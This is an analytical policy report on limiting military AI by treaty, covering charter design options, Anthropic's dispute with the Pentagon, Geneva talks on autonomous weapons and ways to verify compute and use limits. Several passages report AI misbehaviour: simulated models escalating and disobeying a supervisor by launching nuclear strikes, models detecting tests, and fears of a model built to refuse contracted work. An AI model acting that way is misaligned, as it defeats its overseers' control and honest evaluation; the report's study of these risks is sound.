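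| Ban named weapons or functions | The items on the list, such as autonomous weapons | Everything else, including most planning and intelligence work | A weapon that gives its operator two seconds to cancel is not "autonomous" |
| Require a human decision at set points | The listed decisions, such as approving an attack | The work that leads up to each decision | One click counts as a "decision" |
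| Bar developers from supplying armed forces | Sales and services by AI companies | Models that armies build, steal or download | "Supply" means direct sales, so a contractor can resell the model |

Suppose an army gives a general-purpose model satellite images, intercepted calls and records of vehicle movements. The model returns a list of 200 buildings, ranked by how likely each is to contain enemy commanders. An officer approves or rejects each building as a target before anyone attacks. An insurance company could use the same model to rank buildings by fire risk.

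A ban on all military use would forbid an army from using a model to compile a list of buildings, but a civilian intelligence agency could run the model and send the army the list. Drafters could prevent this by banning military purposes, whoever the user is, but inspectors would then have to find out why an analyst wanted the list. The ban would also stop the army from using AI to repair its own software or run its hospitals, and it is hard to imagine a major power accepting that.

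A ban on autonomous weapons, which diplomats have discussed in Geneva, would not affect an army's use of a model to list targets if an officer makes the final choice. Drafters could add "target selection" to the banned functions, but the army would probably reply that its model only prioritises targets and that the officer selects them. Hickey notes that major powers disagree even about what an autonomous weapon is.

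The third design allows the list and relies on the officer's judgment. A US Defense Department directive calls for operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and an understanding between the United States and China reserves decisions on nuclear weapons for people. Neither specifies how much thought a decision needs. An officer with an eight-hour shift has nearly two and a half minutes for each of 200 buildings. If the model lists 2,000, the officer has about 14 seconds for each and can do little except agree. A stricter rule could set a minimum time for each building, give the officer the original images and require a record of every rejection. If the record showed 2,000 approvals and no rejections, that would be a reason to investigate whether the officer's review was making any difference.

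Under the fourth design, the company could not sell the army its model, but the army could download an open-weight model instead. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. Drafters could treat publishing the weights as a form of supply, but that would outlaw open-weight models altogether. This design also conflicts most directly with a duty to share progress, because developers who had to publish their training methods, as under Plan A, would be supplying every army in the world.

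The most workable limit is probably for the charter to name a few military functions and describe in detail the human decision each one requires. This would not affect most military AI. But other countries would struggle to verify compliance, because a building that was hit after a model ranked it first looks the same as one that an analyst picked by hand.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest getting round this by limiting behaviour instead of capabilities. States would watch for the effects of actions, so they could respond only after the damage was done. For example, a charter could forbid attacks on hospitals or power grids whether or not the attacker used AI. Such a rule is easier to check, but it isn't specific to AI, and the laws of war already contain similar rules.

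### Speed, precision and power

Supporters of military limits worry most about speed. If both sides let AI systems react to each other, a small clash could grow before any leader had time to stop it. Hickey cites research suggesting that autonomous weapons may at first reduce deaths, because fewer soldiers are in danger, but could make escalation more likely by making it easier to resort to force.

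Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models played national leaders in a simulated world. The models could negotiate trade deals, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. They chose peaceful actions more often, but all five escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of 12 newer models found that better reasoning didn't solve the problem and that models sometimes disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. All these models are now out of date. The results are a reason not to put a model in command, but they are weaker evidence about a model that advises an officer.

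Opponents of limits answer that speed also saves lives. Missile defences must react in seconds, and a government that keeps the rules may have to defend itself against one that doesn't. A charter could exempt defence, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows work on protection against chemical weapons. The exemption would be fairly simple to apply to a system that shoots down missiles over a country's own cities, but much harder to apply to cyber operations, because searching for a flaw to repair is nearly the same work as searching for one to attack.

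The argument about civilian deaths is more evenly balanced. A model can mistake a school for a barracks, and an army that uses copies of one model everywhere may repeat the same mistake many times. But soldiers also make terrible mistakes, especially when they are tired or afraid, and AI might identify targets more accurately. The number of deaths also depends on how many attacks the army carries out. Suppose an army makes 100 attacks and hits the wrong target in 10 of them. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army attack 400 targets, the number of wrong targets doubles to 20. A promise of greater precision should therefore come with some evidence about how many more attacks an army will carry out.

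Limits on military use might also reduce the pressure to race, because a rival's lead is less frightening if the rival can't use it for war. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams are more careful when they are less worried about a rival winning. The effect depends on each side believing the other's promise. If one side cheats, the honest one falls behind, and open societies could lose the most, because their journalists, courts and employees are more likely to expose violations.

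The strongest objection to limits is probably that a country that complied would be at a military disadvantage if the agreement collapsed. The ease of converting civilian AI to military use weakens this objection a little, because the country could keep excellent civilian models and adapt them fairly quickly. But it would still be short of tested weapons and of officers who knew how to use them.

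The last argument for limits is that military AI could make it easier to seize a government by force. Anyone who wants to do this needs many soldiers and police officers to cooperate, and some may refuse. Weapons that need no soldiers would remove much of this protection, and automated surveillance would make it easier to find opponents. An international treaty may be a poor remedy, since governments have little reason to punish each other for breaking promises about their own citizens. A limit on armed forces would also not cover the police or the secret services. National laws and independent courts would probably help more, and a charter could at least require its parties to pass such laws.

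### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried a much milder version of the fourth design when it supplied the US military but banned two uses of its Claude models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The terms would probably have allowed Claude to rank targets for a human officer.

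In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or consider using the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

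Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The Department then excluded Anthropic under two laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the exclusion under the first law and the ban on contractors were illegal. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one. The Department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The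 court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

The courts differed over whether the Department had good reason to distrust Anthropic. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not see the military's prompts and could not change or switch off a model once the Department had it. The majority in Washington thought the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed.

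A limit that exists only in a contract depends on the customer's honesty, because the supplier cannot see what the customer does. If the supplier instead trains the model to refuse, the limit might work, but the customer may call it sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that a company may decline the government's business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Former US officials who support a rehearing are more concerned about the government's power and warn that the September ruling will "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*.

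The two limits have done little to restrain the military, whoever wins in court. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and by September the Department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Lin's ruling leaves the Department free to choose its suppliers, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would only protect the company from punishment.

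A charter could bind every supplier in the countries that joined, which Anthropic could not do. It would also avoid the Pentagon's main complaint, that a private company was setting the rules. A contract for "all lawful uses" already excludes anything the law forbids, so if Congress turned a treaty limit into American law, the limit would apply to every such contract without any company having to insist on it.

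## What military limits have states accepted?

No treaty in force specifically limits military AI. The general law of war still applies, so an army that uses AI must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive civilian harm. Beyond that, governments have only made political commitments. They have tried longest to agree on stronger limits for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

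### Thirteen years in Geneva

Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties add a separate, optional protocol for each kind of weapon, including one adopted in 1995 that bans lasers designed to blind people. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the laser ban as an example of banning a weapon before anyone used it, and reports that 111 countries had joined it by May 2026. The ban is an encouraging precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the newest CCW protocol dates from 2003 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

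The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so the experts could work on the content without first deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for moving on to negotiations grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

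But the CCW's parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision, however many others support it.

### A definition, at last

The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its main achievement was a working definition that covers weapon systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, unless the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific targets and timing.

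According to an automatic United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, interpreted the definition as depending on what a system can do. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function, so a government could not escape the definition by saying that it had designed a drone for some other job.

The chair also explained that an officer who orders a weapon to attack a particular column of tanks has chosen "a specific group of targets", so the weapon falls outside the definition. If the officer orders it to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the machine identifies which objects qualify, and the definition applies.

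This is an advance, because governments could easily avoid discussing limits by arguing about what an autonomous weapon is. It still leaves out models that only rank targets for an officer.

The report also lists measures to help armies comply with the law of war. Commanders should limit an operation's duration, area and types of target, and should be able to stop a weapon where feasible. Armies should guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily. People cannot transfer responsibility for an attack to a machine.

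Several governments complained that the report had lost its most useful parts, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. Austria said that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted the removal of passages on whether weapons are reliable and predictable, and whether people can trace what the weapons did.

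The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, said the report mostly repeats general principles and gives little practical guidance to people who develop or use autonomous weapons. It wanted one ban on those that target people and another on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had broad support in the group, but the final text left it out.

Turkey accepted the report only on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. It also insisted that nothing in the text required countries to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", although nobody had proposed a duty to share AI progress in these talks. Other countries with arms industries would probably raise the same objection to a charter that combined such a duty with a military limit.

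### What governments wanted next

The parties had to decide in November what the group should do with its report. The United States argued in a working paper for a non-binding document, because governments could update it as technology changed and apply it immediately without ratification. It also said that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use it properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year and settle the remaining disputes during the negotiations. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible, proposed a slower version of the same plan.

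| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted in November | An instrument whose legal form stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

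Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It agreed that people should control these weapons but wanted each government to decide how. That would make the principle almost impossible to enforce, since a government could describe nearly any arrangement as human control.

China said it supported developing rules within the CCW and hoped for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but it did not mention a binding treaty. Israel stressed that the report did not settle the legal form of any future text, and offered to continue "constructive discussion". India wanted enough time to deliberate further and warned against stigmatising new technologies.

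Singapore urged patience. It accepted that many people would consider a binding treaty the gold standard, but argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out. This is a serious point, though it also gives those countries a reason to stay out of any treaty they dislike. Ireland replied, in effect, that ten years of discussion were enough and that further conceptual talks would be inappropriate. The ICRC repeatedly described the group's old mandate as finished.

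### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the final days. Løvold supports a treaty and parts of the account rely on what delegates said in corridors, but the sequence shows how the consensus rule works:

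1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, objections had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on.
3. On Friday afternoon the text proposed a "framework protocol", although few people seemed to know what that was.
4. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
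5. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text still said "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both.
6. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorized the delegation to accept negotiations of any kind. Supporters of a treaty could therefore keep weakening the text, but Russia would not accept any version that included the word "negotiate".

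### What the new mandate covers

The final document directs the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that sets out which principles and requirements of the law of war apply to autonomous weapons and how armies should implement those rules. The experts will consider how existing law applies, what measures would help governments follow it, and whether it needs codifying or developing. Their 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

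The group will meet for ten days in each of the next two years, starting on 1 March 2027. The conference also endorsed the September report and gave the convention's small support unit one more full-time employee.

People disagreed about the result. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called it a "significant step forward", according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, complained that governments had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year", ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

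The mandate goes further than the previous one because the experts, having agreed on the instrument's elements, must now write the instrument itself. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, but that seems only partly true of the United States, which had asked for an explicitly non-binding text and a five-year mandate ending in 2031. Instead, the experts have until 2028 and must consider a binding protocol, though both countries can still block one.

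The consensus rule probably matters more than the mandate's choice of verb. Even if the parties had agreed to "negotiate" a protocol, Russia or the United States could still have refused to adopt it in 2028. But refusing would have been more embarrassing after a promise to negotiate, whereas under the new mandate they can argue that nobody agreed to write a treaty.

### How much support does a treaty have?

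On 29 October, three weeks before the conference ended, the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The resolution called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained.

That vote overstates support for a binding treaty, because a country could vote for "an instrument" while hoping for voluntary guidelines. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding text. At the conference itself, the group counted 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist describes those 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding text or being open to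 negotiating one. They make up more than three-quarters of the convention's parties.

The United States voted for similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024, when opposition came mainly from Russia and a few other countries, but voted against the 2025 version. The resolutions were worded differently, so the votes are not perfectly comparable, but the change in the American vote is hard to explain by wording alone.

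The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but they do not bind governments. Countries that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s after CCW talks produced weaker rules. Most countries joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage many armies from buying them, but it would not legally bind the countries most likely to build them.

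### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made such a promise in 2022. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

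The Lima statement was only a political commitment, and a narrow one. The 2022 promise covered human involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. If an AI system mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles, and a president who had ten minutes to respond ordered a launch, a human would have made the decision as promised, but on the basis of the system's error.

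The nuclear powers have been less willing to accept wording from other countries. In late 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 115 to eight, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control systems. The United States and Russia voted against it. Both governments may still oppose letting a machine launch missiles, but their votes suggest that they prefer promises they have written themselves to a standard that countries without nuclear weapons could use to criticise them.

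### The Trump-Xi understanding

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader understanding with China. He said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in major military action, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported the announcement on 20 November, a few hours before the Geneva conference dropped the word "negotiate".

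An American official's summary is weaker evidence of an agreement than a sentence both sides have published. The understanding would carry more weight if China publicly endorsed the same wording, as it did after the meeting in Lima.

The new understanding covers much more of warfare than the Lima statement but requires less. Control implies that a person can prevent an attack, while an officer who only watches one on a screen is arguably "involved". The announcement set no test for "involved" or for "major". A thousand drones that each destroy one truck could decide a battle, yet a government might say that no single strike was a major action.

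The United States can tell China that humans should be involved in military decisions and still oppose a treaty, telling other countries that it needs no new law to ensure this. The mere fact that the American and Chinese leaders discussed conventional forces is probably the useful part for a charter.

### Declarations and summits

The United States has also proposed voluntary standards for a larger group of countries. Its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) asks governments to test military AI carefully, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. By the end of 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. An early version called for human control of nuclear weapons, but the final one omits this.

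A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost its most important supporters, the United States and China. Both endorsed a short call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States backed a longer document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Both declined to sign the final text of the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine.

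The General Assembly has had more success with very general language. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI throughout its development and use. The vote was 159 to two, with Russia and North Korea against and five abstentions. The resolution asked governments for their views but did not forbid any weapon or practice.

### Laws that leave armies out

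The most important binding laws on AI do not cover military use. The Council of Europe's convention on AI excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor runs them. The Act therefore has no rules for software that ranks targets for an army, although it does regulate the ranking of job applicants by software, which it classes as high-risk. The exemption exists partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states.

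The military exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military purposes. If a company sells the same model to hospitals and to an army, the Act still covers the civilian version, and a military system comes under the Act if someone later uses it for civilian work. The developer of a general-purpose model therefore keeps its ordinary duties even if it has a military customer, but those duties do not limit how the army uses the model.

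### Why nuclear promises come more easily

A leader gives up almost nothing by promising to keep human control of nuclear weapons, because the decision to use them is extremely rare and few presidents would want to hand it to a machine. An army fighting with drones, however, makes thousands of decisions a day. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that finds its own target can continue without that link. Requiring a human decision for every strike would therefore remove an advantage that armies increasingly want.

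Activists told the Associated Press that armies had already used drones that strike targets independently, though only in a few cases. Ireland told the September meeting that autonomous weapons were increasingly common on the battlefield. Blinding lasers and bases in Antarctica were easier to ban than these weapons because no army depended on them.

The number of countries involved offers another explanation, though only a partial one. Two presidents can agree on a sentence between themselves, whereas a single objection can block agreement among 128 governments. But the United States and China also refused to sign the A Coruña text, which was not legally binding and which no country could block for the others. The content of the limits seems to matter at least as much as the voting rule.

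A charter could begin by turning the Lima statement into law, and the nuclear powers might accept this if they wrote the clause themselves. But that clause alone would mostly require them to do what they already intend to do. It would restrain them more if it also covered the systems that warn of an attack and recommend a response, because that is where armed forces have a real reason to use AI.

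## Could anyone check that the parties comply?

A charter could contain three promises that need very different checks: not to train models beyond a limit, not to withhold progress, and not to use AI for certain military purposes. Inspectors could start checking training limits now, because training takes chips, buildings and electricity. Nobody has a reliable way to find out whether a company is keeping an algorithm to itself, or whether an army is using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose.

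### How long would a violation take?

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, a cluster of 10,000 chips delivers

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

It would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, after about 290 days. Sixteen chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's agreement leaves unmonitored, would take about five years to reach the agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, which would fit chips that use less precise arithmetic, doubling their top speed, and run at 50% of that speed.

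The same calculation shows how large a hidden site has to be before it matters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how visible data centres of different sizes are.

| H100 chips | Power | How it looks from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Far more cooling equipment than such a small building normally has | 3 days | 290 days |
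| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 79 years |

Detection gets much worse below about 10,000 chips. A hidden site of that size would need most of a year to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and its staff would have to keep the secret all that time. The same site could exceed MIRI's cap in three days, but would take eight years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP ceiling in some of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A strict cap is therefore much harder to verify than a loose one, which helps to explain why MIRI's proposed monitoring is so intrusive.

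### Registering and inspecting the chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods by readiness and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also considers methods that rely on people, some of which governments could use with little preparation.

| Method | Readiness | What it misses |
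|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips on site | Works now | Sites that nobody declared |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Work now | Chips that owners keep for themselves |
| Satellite images | Work now for sites above about 10 MW | Smaller or well-hidden sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready to use, but with uncertain results | Secrets that a few loyal people keep |
| Register of every new chip | Needs engineering | Chips sold before it began |
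| Chips that prove their location | Needs engineering | What the chips are doing |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Research | Work on undeclared chips |
| Secure counters inside chips | Research | Older chips without them |

New chips are the easiest to register. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's plan, Scher (2025) estimates that roughly three factories produce the main component of AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and track it to a declared data centre.

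Existing chips are more of a problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. These probably have many owners, but 1% of the missing chips would be enough for a hidden site of 10,000. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI matched just 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

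Once owners have declared their chips, inspectors can visit, count them and install cameras to make sure nobody removes them. This needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) stresses that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet. Inspections would be politically difficult, though, because foreign inspectors would need to enter some of the country's most valuable buildings.

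A less intrusive method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded challenge from servers at known locations. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the method fails if the owner can extract the secret key that identifies the chip, and Scher and Thiergart think today's chips probably need better protection against this.

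### What are the chips doing?

A registered chip can still take part in a forbidden training run. The surest way to prevent this is to switch the chip off and check that it stays off, which MIRI's agreement allows when inspectors can't establish what a chip is doing. But the agreement is also meant to keep existing AI services running, so inspectors would need a way to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

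One approach resembles a financial audit. The owner declares every job the chips have done, and inspectors re-run a sample in a data centre that both sides trust. They then compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done in that time. If the gap is small enough, the chips had too little spare capacity for a forbidden training run.

How much computing inspectors can safely miss depends on the limit. In 30 days, 10,000 chips can do about 10²⁵ FLOP of work. If inspectors can account for 95% of it, the missing 5% comes to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a month. At that rate, a hidden project would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, but would take 16 years to reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. The audit also needs a data centre that American and Chinese officials both trust, and nobody has built one.

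Software can also recognise training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested this software against owners who try to disguise training. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about slowing the connections between groups of chips. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, because that takes little communication, but they couldn't efficiently exchange the updates that a large training run needs. This may not work for long, since start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections.

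The most precise method would have each chip count its own operations. H100 chips already do this, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and an owner could probably interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, it would have fallen by a factor of between 400 and 6,500 by then.

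### Spies and whistleblowers

The methods described so far work only on chips that inspectors know about. Governments would depend on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find the others.

In one test with a small sample, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they base their detection limit of 10,000 chips on this test alone, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are of limited help, because a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine can also draw 10 MW day and night. If a government hid a site, others couldn't be sure of finding it even if it held 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

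Whistleblowers can reveal a site of any size. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests copying an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also consider offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors would interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows its inspectors to interview staff.

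Large projects are more vulnerable to whistleblowers. If each insider had an independent 1% chance of reporting the secret in a given year, a project with 500 insiders would have a 99% chance of exposure that year. These numbers are invented, and the long survival of the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that they overstate the chance of exposure in a police state. People who fear for their relatives don't decide independently, and many insiders may not know what the project is for.

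### A limit that weakens every year

Better algorithms would undermine a fixed limit even if every party obeyed it. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today and that this falls threefold each year. After n years it takes

10²⁴ / 3ⁿ FLOP.

After five years of better algorithms, the training would need about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which MIRI's agreement requires permission. Sixteen chips could do it in about a week. Someone with only sixteen chips would take five years if they started at once, but about two and a half if they waited 18 months for better algorithms and then trained for a little under a year.

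Progress can also arrive suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given performance to about a seventh, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

MIRI would restrict research to slow progress in training algorithms. A duty to publish better algorithms would speed it up, and every disclosure would make a limit on the computing power used for training harder to enforce. The two duties are compatible only if the sharing duty excludes most training methods or the limit applies to something other than computing power.

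### Is anyone holding something back?

A missing disclosure is harder to prove than an undeclared data centre, which is itself evidence of a breach. The inspector has to show that the developer knew about a result before the deadline, and the developer can reply that the result seemed unimportant or that nobody had finished testing it.

Research also leaves few physical traces. Scher cites a 2025 study of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s could do that much work in under four days, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer that wants to be confident in a new method will eventually have to try it on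 a big cluster.

The inspectors' best chance is probably to compare the code for each large training run with a register of the methods that developers have disclosed. Under a sharing duty, a relevant new method missing from the register would be evidence of a violation, but an honest developer could correct the mistake by disclosing it. Under MIRI's research ban, any relevant new method in the code would be evidence of a violation, even if it had been disclosed. An AI system could do the comparison so that no foreign inspector had to read the code, though both sides would need to be sure that it was given the right code and that nobody had found a way to fool it.

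Inspectors could also look for models that used little computing and only known methods but did surprisingly well in tests. The developer would then need to explain the result. Such a result would justify further investigation but would not prove a violation, because nobody can predict very accurately how capable a model will be, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

Checking compliance also requires access to the model. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can't learn about systems a company uses only internally by testing its public products. They also list two rules that sound similar but require very different checks. If a developer must share a particular model, inspectors need to confirm that the answers come from that model. If it must share its best model, they also need to confirm that the developer has no better one, which requires knowing about every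 model it has.

Employees may know more than any test can show. Scher suggests that five or more people from different parts of a company could sign regular statements that it is complying. American chief executives already certify their companies' financial reports this way and can face criminal charges for false statements. Inspectors could also work inside the company full-time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But only a handful of people may understand a new algorithm. Using the invented 1% chance from above for each person, a secret that ten people knew would have only about a 10% chance of coming out in a year.

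As AI does more of the research, inspectors may have even fewer people to question. AI systems' work is easier to record than employees' work, and monitoring it raises fewer legal objections, but inspectors can monitor it only on chips they can find. In the 2025 talk, Scher called verification one of the weak points of MIRI's research ban. A sharing duty is probably a little easier to verify than a ban, because companies would have less reason to hide their progress if they expected their rivals to disclose too.

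### The same file in a hospital and a headquarters

A hospital and an army headquarters could use the same model, in which case inspectors who calculated a hash of its weights would get the same result in both places. The two uses would differ in the data people give the model, the questions they ask and what they do with the answers. To find out whether an army was using the model to choose targets, an inspector would have to read those questions and answers, which in wartime would be among the army's most closely guarded secrets.

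AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurements used to tell Soviet missiles apart. The nearest candidate is interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, but Fujimoto and Benz note that its methods can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even much better methods would reveal a model's capabilities but not how an army was using it.

Baker and colleagues suggest limiting models specialised for military purposes, which inspectors might recognise from weapons data in the training material. Such a limit would miss general-purpose models that armies use without retraining. It would also miss many specialised models, because a narrow military task may need only a small model, and the methods Baker and colleagues describe are for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

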